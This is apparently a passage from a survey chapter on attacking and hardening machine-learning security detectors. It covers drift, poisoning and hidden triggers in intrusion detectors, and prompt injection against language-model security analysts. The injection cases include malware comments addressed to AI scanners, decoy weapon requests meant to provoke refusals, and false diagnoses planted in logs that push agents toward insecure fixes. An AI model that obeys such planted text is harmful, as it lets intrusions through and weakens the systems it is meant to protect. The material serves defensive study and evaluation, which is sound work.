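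Attacks also change for reasons unrelated to the detector. A criminal group may switch tools because the old one no longer works on current versions of Windows. If the new tool leaves different traces, the detector may miss more attacks, even though the group wasn't trying to evade it.

Attackers may also change their methods because the detector caught them. The immediate effect is again more missed attacks, and a defender often can't tell whether a group changed tools for convenience or to avoid detection. Retraining the detector to recognise the new tool will keep working if the group has no reason to change again, but a group that is reacting to the detector will also react to the retrained version.

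### Why shuffled tests hide the decline

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much the chronological order of the data matters in detecting malicious Android apps. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Two well-known classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 when they shuffled all three years together. The scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

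Shuffling puts members of nearly every malware family in the training data, including families that did not exist when a real detector would have been trained. The training data also includes new kinds of harmless software and variants that attackers wrote to get past earlier detectors, so few test samples are of a kind the detector has not been trained on.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. All training examples must be older than all test examples. The harmless and malicious examples in each test period must come from the same dates, or a model may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malicious examples in the test must also match the share in real use. They summarise performance f over N test periods as the area under time:

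AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ (f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

A detector with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7. Because AUT is a single average, it does not show whether the ranking of detectors changed over time. A neural network had the best AUT over the two years (0.64), but one of the older classifiers beat it in the first few months.

For network traffic, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) repeated the comparison on the corrected CICIDS2017 data. It trained detectors on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested them on the rest. Random forests still caught 99.5% of attacks, but their false-positive rate was 1.6% instead of the intended 1%. On a network with a million harmless connections a day, the difference is 6,000 extra false alerts. For attack types left out of training, the detection rate averaged only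 70% for random forests and 37% for XGBoost.

The small decline on known attacks is not reassuring, because the recording covers five days and every known attack type appears in both portions. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however researchers divide it. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) instead uses UGR16, an unbroken record of several weeks of real traffic from an internet provider. Even preparing such data can leak information from later traffic into earlier records, so *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) advises researchers to rescale features using only past data.

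Even a time-ordered test can't show how attackers would react to the detector under test, because the recordings predate it.

### Where an attacker can enter the retraining cycle

| Step | What the defender does | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathers recent telemetry | Send traffic or run programs that the sensors record |
| Label | Marks events as harmless or malicious | Stay unnoticed, so that the activity counts as harmless |
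| Select | Filters new data and decides which old examples to keep | Keep each change too small for the filter, or alter stored examples |
| Train | Fits the new model | Usually nothing without access to the training system |
| Validate | Tests the new model | Influence recent test data, or rely on a weakness the test doesn't cover |
| Deploy | Replaces the old model | Exploit the weakness |

Outsiders can often influence the data collected for retraining without breaking into anything. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* gives the examples of honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks) and public malware collections. Both take in samples that attackers supply.

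Labelling is harder to protect. No team can check millions of events by hand, so teams commonly treat everything that raised no alarm as harmless. An intrusion that the old detector missed is then labelled harmless, which helps train the new detector to miss it too. Waiting improves the labels but can take a long time. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts on new apps take about a year to settle.

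Detectors that use host records have the same weakness. F-Secure's *poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* considers a shared model built from many computers' reports of which programs start which others. An attacker who controls one computer can report many rare but irrelevant program launches. With so many launches rated as unusual, the one the attacker is planning no longer stands out.

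### A threshold that rises week by week

Suppose a detector monitors how much the employee's laptop in the running example uploads each night. Every Monday it sets its alarm threshold to 1.25 times the previous week's largest nightly upload, excluding nights when it raised an alarm. Ordinary uploads peak at 2 gigabytes, so the threshold is 2.5 gigabytes. The thief controls the laptop and wants 8 gigabytes of files that will be available for only one night, so the thief can't spread the theft over several weeks.

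Once a week, the thief uploads worthless data equal to 96% of the current threshold, T, so the next week's threshold is 1.25 × 0.96 × T = 1.2T.

| Week | Threshold (GB) | Thief's upload (GB) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.40 | No |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.88 | No |
| 3 | 3.60 | 3.46 | No |
| 4 | 4.32 | 4.15 | No |
| 5 | 5.18 | 4.98 | No |
| 6 | 6.22 | 5.97 | No |
| 7 | 7.46 | 7.17 | No |
| 8 | 8.96 | 8.00 (the theft) | No |

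In week 1, the theft would have been more than three times the threshold. A thief who was less sure of the threshold could stay at 88% of it, but would need 13 weeks of preparation instead of seven.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this kind of attack on a detector for Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which traffic on all the links usually varies together. It split each measurement into a part explained by these directions and a remainder, and raised an alarm if the remainder was large. To hide a later flood of traffic between two nodes, the attacker had a compromised node send extra traffic along the same route, adding the most when the route was already busy. PCA then treated large swings on that route as normal, so the flood left only a small remainder.

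*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that the detector missed 3.67% of floods without poisoning and 28% after one week in which the extra traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who could see traffic across the whole network raised this to 38%. When the load grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks, whereas a single week of poisoning needed an increase of about 18% to do the same. Before each retraining, the detector discarded periods that it had flagged, but this removed only about 5% of the extra traffic in the slower attacks.

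The experiments over several weeks used simulated traffic with no drift. On Abilene's real six-month record, PCA often worked poorly from one week to the next even without an attacker. Poisoning can therefore work in conditions that favour the detector, but the results don't show how fast it would work where traffic is already changing. Drift might also help the attacker, because the defender could mistake a slow increase caused by the attack for normal drift.

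### Hidden triggers

An attacker can also train a detector to miss attacks that carry a particular pattern, called a trigger, while it works normally on everything else. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) examined attackers who can add traffic but cannot change its labels or interfere with training. The classifiers took as input connection summaries grouped into 30-second windows.

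The attacker first trains a decision tree on a small collection of similar traffic to learn which features matter most, then finds a real sequence of malicious connections with high values for those features. A machine the attacker controls repeats this sequence amid its ordinary activity. If the defender labels the mixture as harmless, the next model learns to associate the sequence with harmless traffic. The attacker can later add the sequence to a real attack.

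In tests on traffic from a botnet (a group of hijacked computers), poisoning 0.1% of the training examples let up to 70% of attacks with the trigger pass as harmless. At 1%, the figure was 95%. F1 on ordinary test data changed by less than 0.04 on average, so a normal accuracy check would probably miss the poisoning. The attack worked less well on a neural network that used features from an autoencoder, which compresses its input. That model let through only 7% with 1% of the examples poisoned, and 63% with 10% poisoned. Severi and colleagues concede that some of their generated triggers might break the rules of real network connections.

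Later experiments needed even fewer poisoned records but gave the attacker more control over them. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, altered training records in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 directly. Timing features made the best triggers. They state in their abstract that poisoning 0.001% of the data is enough for a high success rate, but at that level only 28% of password-guessing attacks got through. All of them got through at 0.005%, or 50 records in a million.

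Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, attacked the old examples that a defender keeps for retraining. Defenders need these examples because a model retrained only on new attacks forgot almost everything it had learned earlier, and its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Keeping 10% of each class restored accuracy to 99.9%. But an attacker with edit access to the stored examples could plant a timing trigger that let through 95% to 100% of the attacks carrying it, while overall accuracy stayed above 97%.

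| Study | Attacker's control | Share poisoned | Marked attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, decision trees | Adds traffic | 0.1% | Up to 70% |
| Severi and colleagues, decision trees | Adds traffic | 1% | 95% |
| Spelter and colleagues, password guessing | Alters training records | 0.001% | 28% |
| Spelter and colleagues, password guessing | Alters training records | 0.002% | 79% |
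| Spelter and colleagues, password guessing | Alters training records | 0.005% | 100% |
| Ariffin and colleagues | Alters stored examples | Part of the store | 95–100% |

Ariffin and colleagues also changed the label of every stored example, which reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%. This sabotage is much less worrying than a hidden trigger, because any test would reveal it before the model went into use. Their attacker also needs write access to the defender's storage, and might be able to use it to disable the detector more directly.

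### Countermeasures

A test environment can supply **trusted reference data** that outsiders could not influence. Before adopting a new threshold, the team in the earlier example could check whether it still catches a staged upload of 4 gigabytes. The threshold would fail this check in week 4, long before the theft. The check works because the team can predict what a weakened threshold will miss. A hidden trigger is harder to test for because the reference data doesn't contain the attacker's secret pattern. Severi and colleagues trained an anomaly detector on clean traffic and used it to look for poisoned examples, but its F1 never exceeded 0.02.

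Spelter and colleagues made better use of a small trusted data set by training a second model on it. They changed one feature at a time and looked for features that affected the two models differently. When the trigger was in connection duration, that feature clearly stood out. With one of the other triggers, a feature unrelated to the trigger ranked slightly above the correct one. They then removed the parts of the network that responded most to the trigger and retrained the rest on clean data. This cut the success rate of attacks carrying the trigger to between 1% and 3% at four of the five poisoning levels, but 26% got through at the fifth. Reference data also age, and data from a test range cannot show whether a model has learned the company's new backup program.

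**Robust statistics** limit how much a few extreme values can change a model. Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, also called Antidote, replaced the variance in PCA with a measure based on the median absolute deviation:

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

Antidote also set the alarm threshold by a more robust method. For a given amount of extra traffic, it roughly halved the attacker's success rate. When the poisoning grew by 2% a week, Antidote missed less than 20% of floods after ten weeks, compared with over 50% for ordinary PCA. Faster poisoning lost its effect after a few weeks because Antidote rejected more and more of it. But the attacker had designed the extra traffic to fool ordinary PCA, and Nelson did not establish what the worst attack on Antidote would be.

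Medians protect a detector only while most of the data are clean. Suppose the laptop's threshold is 2.5 times the median nightly upload, with ordinary uploads of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0 gigabytes. A thief who inflates one night a week can raise the threshold only from 2.5 to 2.75 gigabytes. A thief who inflates four nights a week controls the median and can get the threshold above 8 gigabytes in two weeks, much faster than under the original rule. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) argues that most standard defences are poorly suited to models that learn from one batch of data after another, because they assume that only a small fraction of the data is poisoned.

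**Delayed adoption** means waiting before training on new data. If analysts discover an intrusion during the wait, they can discard the affected data before it changes the detector. The labels may also improve in the meantime.

**Provenance and rollback** help when poisoning is discovered later. Provenance is a record of which machine each training example came from, when it arrived and who or what labelled it. If investigators find that the laptop was compromised from week 1, the team can use this record to remove its data and then recalculate the threshold. Rollback, returning to an earlier model, is faster, but the team must know which version predates the poisoning. It also loses whatever the newer versions had correctly learned. The evidence for these measures is weaker than for robust statistics. Ariffin and colleagues conclude that protecting stored examples is essential, but their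 experiments measured the damage and did not test how well such protection works.

### Adapting quickly without being steered

A detector that learns quickly from recent activity can also be misled quickly. Suppose the employee installs a backup program that uploads 5 gigabytes every night, and an analyst confirms on the first night that it is harmless. The table compares the original threshold rule with two slower ones. One limits each weekly rise to 5%, and the other uses data from five weeks earlier.

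| Rule | Weeks of preparation before the theft passes | Weeks of false alarms from the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 1 |
| Rise of at most 5% a week | 24 | 15 |
| Data from five weeks earlier | 35 | 5 |

Both slower rules make the thief take longer, but they also make the false alarms last longer. The delay does better than the limit on both counts because the thief has to raise the threshold in several small steps, each taking five weeks, while the approved backup needs only one step. This advantage depends on the analyst's judgement, because a thief who persuaded the analyst that a single 8-gigabyte upload was a backup would not need to poison the detector.

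elShehaby and Matrawy found that frequent updates can make an attacker's knowledge of the old model less useful, so slow retraining has another drawback. However, the extended *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that malware classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining. A defender can ease the trade-off between fast and slow retraining by adding new examples of confirmed attacks to the training data at once, and waiting before adding activity that counts as harmless only because it raised no alarm.

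## How attackers manipulate language models that analyse security data

An attacker can try to change what a language model does by placing text in data the model reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. Models that analyse security data are vulnerable because they read text that attackers wrote and may act on it. Prompt injection is faster than poisoning a detector, which can take weeks and has no effect until the defender retrains the detector.

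### How a language-model analyst works

A language-model analyst is a language model connected to tools for searching logs and opening files. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes similar agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. An alert, a ticket or a timer starts the agent. It queries telemetry over several rounds, choosing each query based on earlier results. It then submits a diagnosis and a remedy to a person or to another agent that carries out the remedy.

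In the running example, an alert about the large upload might trigger the analyst. It would look up which account had logged on to the file server, list the programs on that employee's laptop, read the script that the attachment started and open the email that carried the attachment. It might then recommend isolating the laptop. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of autonomy, from a model that answers one request to an agent that plans, acts and learns continuously. At the higher levels, a wrong judgement can lead the agent to change the network directly, instead of misleading a person as it would at the lower levels.

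Attackers write much of the text that these language models analyse, including emails, attachment filenames and comments in scripts. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists parts of logs that can also contain attackers' text, such as requested web addresses, the name a browser reports for itself, domain names a machine looks up and usernames tried at a login page. *LogJack* (2026), a test of agents that debug cloud systems, adds error messages, because an application that fails on unexpected input usually logs that input. Someone without an account can therefore put a sentence into a company's logs by typing it into a form. A single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

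### What the benchmarks measure

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, staged eight attacks in the cloud network of a fictional company and stored the logs in 57 database tables. An agent receives an alert and some related clues, then queries the tables to find a particular item, such as an account or address, that belongs to another alert. The test has 589 questions, and a correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn part of a point if it contains findings from earlier steps in the investigation, with 0.4 for the step just before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on.

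The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, compared with 0.582 for GPT-5.1 and 0.293 for the older GPT-4o. Because partial answers earn some credit, Opus 4.5 answered at most 61% of the questions fully correctly. Its scores averaged from 0.49 on an intrusion with many manual steps to 0.83 on a case of email fraud.

Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *CyberSOCEval*, tested a narrower skill with multiple-choice questions. For 609 of these, they ran malware on an isolated machine and asked models about the resulting logs. Models answered 23% to 34% correctly, where a correct answer had to include every correct option and no others. On questions about published threat reports, models scored 43% to 53% when given images of the pages, and five to ten percentage points more when given the extracted text.

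Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably score higher. But more computing effort doesn't always help. *Sorry, I can't help with that* (Bianco, 2026) summarises a comparison by Cisco's research group Talos of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings. No combination was clearly best, and higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers.

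More importantly, neither test includes an active opponent. The attackers in *ExCyTIn-Bench* had finished before the agent began, and nobody planted text to mislead it. Every question also starts from an alert about a real attack, so the agent never has to recognise a false alarm, although false alarms and benign triggers take up much of a SOC's time. Because the answers come from recorded alerts, the benchmark does not measure whether an agent can find activity that other detectors missed. *CyberSOCEval* uses only files already known to be malicious. A model could get full marks on both tests and still dismiss a real intrusion because an attacker planted one misleading sentence in a log.

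### Text that changes the verdict

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports a Talos survey of 84 malware samples that contain text meant for AI analysis tools. The samples come from four malware families and were collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. A comment in the script, addressed to AI tools, describes it as a harmless program for generating prime numbers. The comment has no effect when the script runs, and the script contains no code for prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

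The samples are evidence of real attempts. In Talos's own laboratory tests, the best techniques pushed the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time, but this doesn't show how often deployed scanners have passed such malware. Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, applies the 35% figure to the techniques in general, which makes the typical one look more effective than it is. A comment takes almost no effort to add, so even a low success rate may make it worthwhile.

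Pandey and Bhujang tested planted text in logs instead of files. In each test, they gave GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, 120 artificial records of attacks and added text to one field that an attacker could control. The model recognised every attack when the text bluntly ordered it to disregard earlier instructions. When the text falsely claimed to come from the organisation's own security staff, the model, with no protection, labelled 68% of the attacks as harmless. Its success against blunt orders indicates that the manipulation caused these errors, rather than a general inability to spot attacks.

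Summaries were easier to manipulate than labels. Text imitating the end of a log entry, followed by a false conclusion, distorted 96% of the summaries. These summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but they hardly ever labelled the event harmless outright. A SOC that checked only for wrong labels would miss nearly all of these failures.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted a 92% success rate for blunt orders, but none worked against the real model. Results on prompt injection can therefore go out of date quickly, including the 68% and 96% figures.

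### Content that triggers a refusal

AI developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some attackers try to provoke a refusal so that the model never reports their malware. *GuardBreaker*, an article the security company ESET published in September 2026, describes an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a group ESET considers aligned with Russia. Early in the attack, the group used a script that downloads MATCHBOIL, a program that installs further malware. A comment in the script contains a fake request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

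The comment shows that the group expected an AI scanner and tried to make it refuse, but not that any scanner did. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, August 2026) also describes this as an attempt. The headline of *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) presents a similar trick as successful, but ESET describes related cases in malicious software packages, including findings from the Hades campaign, as attempts to interfere with scanners. In another package, the attacker repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window and push the malicious code out of it.

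The harm from a refusal depends on how the rest of the system handles it. If a scanner treats a missing verdict as "no malware found", the file gets through. If the scanner holds the file until someone examines it, the attacker gains only a delay. Bianco warns that even a delay may give an intruder time to finish, and that refusals can halt an investigation run by agents.

### False telemetry that leads to a harmful remedy

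The attack by Pasquini and colleagues plants a false explanation for a fault and a plausible remedy that would make the system less secure, without ordering the agent to do anything. The attacker needs no account with special rights and no knowledge of the agent.

In one demonstration, an agent based on GPT-4o investigated faults in a social-network application. The attack program listed the application's pages and forms open to outsiders, then sent requests designed to fail. One was a request to follow a nonexistent user. In place of the username, the program put a sentence that attributed the errors to outdated server software and recommended an upgrade from a source the attacker had chosen. The application logged this sentence as part of the failed request. The many failed requests also set off an alert, which started the agent.

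The agent examined several measurements of network traffic and memory before opening the web server's log in its fifth step and reading the planted sentence. It then recommended adding the attacker's software source, which would have let the attacker install programs on the server. It also looked up the server's exact software version and included it in the diagnosis, a true detail that could make the false explanation more convincing to a person checking it.

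Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies. The agent proposed the attacker's remedy in 90% of the trials. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1, a newer and better model. Ten conventional prompt injections, each tried three times on one of the easiest targets, all failed, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of those runs. A false diagnosis looks much more like ordinary evidence than a conventional injection does, and of three programs designed to detect prompt injection, one missed 85% of the planted texts and the other two missed all of them.

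The attack succeeded in a laboratory, where the researchers counted harmful recommendations rather than completed break-ins and used another language model to judge whether each recommendation matched the attacker's aim. The applications had no real fault for the agent to find, and a real one might have produced evidence that competed with the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on security agents too, because those agents read similar logs with similar tools, but the experiments covered only agents that maintain computer systems.

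None of these cases is a confirmed failure of a deployed model. This is only limited reassurance, because a successful manipulation would often leave no evidence except a closed alert that nobody had reason to reopen.

### Treating telemetry as data

A common defence is to mark the text in log fields as untrusted data and instruct the model not to follow it. Pandey and Bhujang tested this defence alone and with two additions. One was a filter that removed suspicious words before the model read the text, and the other restricted the model's output to a few fixed choices. The table shows how often the manipulation succeeded.

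| Defence | False claim of authority, labels | Imitated end of log, summaries | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Marked fields | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and word filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and fixed choices | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The average includes planted texts that never worked, so it makes the remaining risk look small. Limiting the model to fixed choices had the best average but did worse than marking alone against false claims of authority. Fixed choices prevent a model from writing a misleading paragraph, but the planted text may still affect which choice it makes. The attackers in this test did not adapt their texts to the defences.

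Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes the attacker's words before the agent can read them. Before deploying the agent, the defender sends a unique marker through every page and form of the application, then searches the telemetry for it to find which fields outsiders can fill. AIOpsShield then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, so that a username might become "User 12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell when two events involve the same user.

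With AIOpsShield in place, every attack in the experiments failed. The defence barely affected the agent's performance on 12 maintenance tasks, each run three times. The agent succeeded in 17 runs with the defence and 18 without it. But the defender has to find every field that outsiders can fill, and the experiments did not include an attacker who searched for one that AIOpsShield had missed.

The method also suits maintenance better than security analysis. An engineer can usually repair a server without knowing what visitors typed, but a security analyst often needs the exact text. For example, an attempt to inject commands into a database may be visible only in the text of a web request. Replacing that text with a label would hide the attack along with any planted instructions.

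Talos recommends that defenders treat planted text as a warning sign. Fetterman argues that instructions to a model have to be in plain text and so are always detectable. This is convincing for comments like FRUITSHELL's, because ordinary scripts rarely contain messages to AI scanners. It is much less convincing for false diagnoses, which specialised detectors mostly missed even though they were also in plain text.

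### Limiting the damage from a wrong answer

A defender can also accept that some manipulation will succeed and restrict what the agent may do. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model can choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a process or disabling an account. The model supplies the target, and ordinary software checks its format and writes the command. Planted text can still influence the choice, but it can't make the model write an arbitrary command.

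In a live test with three staged attacks, the model proposed 41 actions. In the first attack, it correctly proposed 36 times to block the attacker's address. In the second, it proposed stopping a process but took the target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected the command. In the third, it should have disabled a stolen account but proposed four times to block an address. The system carried out none of these actions because the researchers had set it to wait for human approval.

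Koutidis and colleagues count all these errors as contained, but the format check would not have caught the last four. It accepts any valid address, whether it belongs to an attacker or to the company's most important customer. The short list of permitted actions therefore prevents some kinds of damage, but it does not prevent a harmful choice among those actions. The CRATE experiment showed that a response agent can cause more damage by shutting off healthy machines than it prevents.

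The researchers also placed a filter in front of the model. The filter uses a language model to check incoming text for injections and outgoing text for confidential information. They tested it on 200 malicious prompts, mostly disguised as log entries, and 1,000 harmless log lines.

| Setup | Injections recognised | Harmless lines blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without filter | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 s |
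| Full filter | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 s |
| Small model that passes only suspicious text to the filter | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 s |

The delay is acceptable for an investigation that takes minutes but not for approving logins. At 14 seconds per item, one computer could check about 6,000 items a day, so the Illinois SOC would have needed between four and 22 such computers for its daily alerts. The small model avoided the delay but missed many more attacks. The 94.5% figure is also weak evidence about false diagnoses, because the malicious prompts came from public collections of requests designed to make models misbehave.

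### Independent evidence and human review

A planted explanation is less dangerous if the agent must confirm it with a record the attacker can't write. For FRUITSHELL, endpoint software could show the supposed prime-number program opening a connection to an outside machine. For the false diagnosis in the social-network test, a list of installed software and its known faults could show whether the server needed an upgrade.

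The second source has to confirm the cause, not just the symptom. In the social-network test, the attacker produced real errors by sending bad requests, so an agent that checked only whether errors had increased would have found support for the false story. Two logs are also not independent if the attacker can write to both. Combining sources can introduce errors too, as in the ARENA run where a language model failed to connect related records in one log format. The experiments on planted text did not measure how much such cross-checks help, so this defence is based more on reasoning than on data.

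When a model refuses to analyse a file, the safest rule is never to treat the missing verdict as a harmless one. The system can pass the file to a conventional scanner or run it in isolation, since neither requires an answer from a language model, and send it to a person if doubt remains. Human review takes time, which attackers can exploit. If each refused file takes five minutes to examine, 500 files with a decoy comment would take more than 40 hours. ESET warns that attackers might steer agents towards steps that require human review. Treating the decoy as a sign of malware would reduce this work, because developers have no reason to put a request for weapon designs in a normal business script.

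Bianco proposes letting organisations set their own limits on models and lift particular safeguards when an authorised investigation requires it. This would prevent many needless refusals. But the organisation would have to protect those settings from intruders, and a false diagnosis can still mislead a model that refuses less.

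## How defences are hardened and tested against adaptive attackers

Hardening means changing a defence so that attackers have to do more to get past it. Developers can train a learned detector on disguised attacks, choose features that are difficult to change, combine several models or hide how the detector reacts. Each method assumes something about what the attacker can do, and the defence may fail if that assumption is wrong. Replaying old attacks won't reveal the failure, so the test needs an attacker who adapts to the defence.

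### Training on disguised attacks

Adversarial training adds altered attacks, correctly labelled as malicious, to the training data. As before, let V(x) be the set of variants of an attack x that would still achieve its purpose. The developer looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in V(x) of L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

Here f is the detector, y is the correct label, L measures the detector's error and E is the average over the training examples. The attacker chooses the variant that causes the largest error (the inner maximum), and the defender chooses the parameters that minimise the average of those errors (the outer minimum). For harmless traffic, V(x) contains only x, because the attacker doesn't control it. Training alternates between searching for a variant of each attack that causes a large error and adjusting the model to reduce that error.

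Nobody can search the whole of V(x), so developers usually apply FGSM or PGD within a small range around each feature's value. This range includes combinations of features that no traffic could have and leaves out large changes that an attacker could easily make. In the invented data-theft example, a range of 0.1 around the original upload rate of 0.9 excludes the rate of 0.4 that evaded the detector. A weak search is also a problem because the detector learns to resist only the variants that the search finds.

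Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, trained six classifiers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data, with PGD-altered records making up half of the training set. This adversarial training lowered combined accuracy across seven kinds of alteration from 80.9% to 80.3%. Accuracy rose from 95.9% to 96.5% on PGD records but fell from 95.7% to 91.4% on records altered with SPSA, a method that estimates slopes by querying the model. It stayed at about 49% on records in which every feature had shifted by a twentieth of its standard deviation.

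Training on unrealistic alterations might still protect a model against realistic attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2023), using seven data sets for text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Training on unrealistic attacks sometimes protected a model as well as training on realistic ones, but in other cases it helped only a little. A developer therefore can't assume that feature-space training is either useless or sufficient. A reasonable compromise is to train on unrealistic alterations, which are easy to generate in large numbers, and keep a smaller set of working attacks for the test.

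### Features that are costly to change

A thief who slows an upload still sends the same amount of data out of the company. If a detector adds up everything a laptop sends out over a month, the thief has to steal less, wait longer or take the added risk of spreading the theft over several machines. This method depends on the developer knowing which features an attack relies on, and on harmless activity looking different on those features. The detector would also need information about approved backup services to keep false alarms down.

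A detector can still be evaded if it relies little on the features that an attacker cannot change. In *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries* (May 2026), Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues trained programs to evade detectors of botnet traffic. The detectors still failed when the programs could change only features that an attacker could plausibly influence, although the attacks became somewhat less efficient. A developer can check for this weakness by removing the easily changed features and measuring how well the detector works without them.

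### Combining models

An ensemble combines several models so that one may catch a disguised attack that another misses. Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of disguised attacks, and the ensemble raises an alarm whenever any of them does. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of the attacks. If they rely on the same features, the figure could stay at 20%. Records that Alatawi altered to evade one neural network also evaded many other detectors, so independence is a poor assumption for models trained on the same data. This alarm rule also increases false positives. Three independent detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless events would together flag about 0.3%.

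*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines seven classifiers, an autoencoder that rechecks every record the classifiers consider harmless, and adversarial training. The paper tested it against records altered by a neural network and records altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of the KDD Cup data, the system had the best F1 against both. On UNSW-NB15, it scored lower than one of its own classifiers, which had received no adversarial training and simply labels each record like its nearest neighbours in the training data. That classifier had an F1 of 82.0% against the neural network's alterations and 83.0% against FGSM, compared with 79.8% and 78.1% for the full system.

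The autoencoder could also produce many false alerts. Soltani and colleagues set its threshold to flag the worst-reconstructed 5% of validation records. If the same share of harmless traffic exceeded that threshold in use, a network with a million harmless connections a day would get about 50,000 false alerts.

### Hiding or falsifying the detector's reactions

An attacker who learns by trial and error needs to know how each attempt went. The defender can obscure this by adding random noise to the detector's answers, switching between several models or giving misleading answers. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) proposes a way to mislead the attacker, called adaptive feature poisoning. The method looks for changes in traffic that suggest someone is probing the detector, works out which features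 the attacker is probably exploiting, and slightly alters those features, without corrupting the training data. The attacker then draws false conclusions from indirect signs such as response times.

Adding random noise to a detector's answers gives limited protection if the attacker can repeat a probe. If each answer contains independent noise with standard deviation s, the noise in the average of n answers has a standard deviation of s/√n, so 100 repetitions reduce it tenfold. A detector that always gives the same false answer to the same probe avoids this weakness, but the attacker can still try many slightly different probes. Occasional false answers did little to stop NetMasquerade. Hiding feedback does nothing against an attacker who doesn't use it, such as one who slows every upload as a precaution.

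### Certified bounds

Testing can only find ways past a detector, whereas a certificate proves that none exist within a stated limit. The usual technique for neural networks is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a record, adds random noise to the features of each and takes the majority verdict. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every feature and the detector flags a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. No change to the record shorter than

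R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the majority verdict, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and length is ordinary straight-line distance. Because the defender estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted this idea to network traffic. Adding the same amount of noise to every input suits the pixels of an image, but traffic features differ greatly in scale and in how far they can move before the verdict changes, so BARS learns a suitable noise distribution for them. The paper applied BARS to three traffic-analysis systems, including Kitsune.

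The limit R applies to changes in features, but an attacker changes the traffic from which the features are computed. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, R is 0.23. The thief who lowers the upload rate from 0.9 to 0.4 changes that feature by 0.5, more than twice R. Covering that change would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.21, which would blur the difference between thefts and ordinary backups. The thief could also split the upload into two connections, which would give the detector two new records that the original record's certificate would not cover.

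A certificate can also be stricter than necessary, because it covers combinations of features that no traffic could produce. It guarantees only that a verdict is stable, so if the detector already misses an attack, smoothing may certify that wrong verdict.

### How to run an adaptive evaluation

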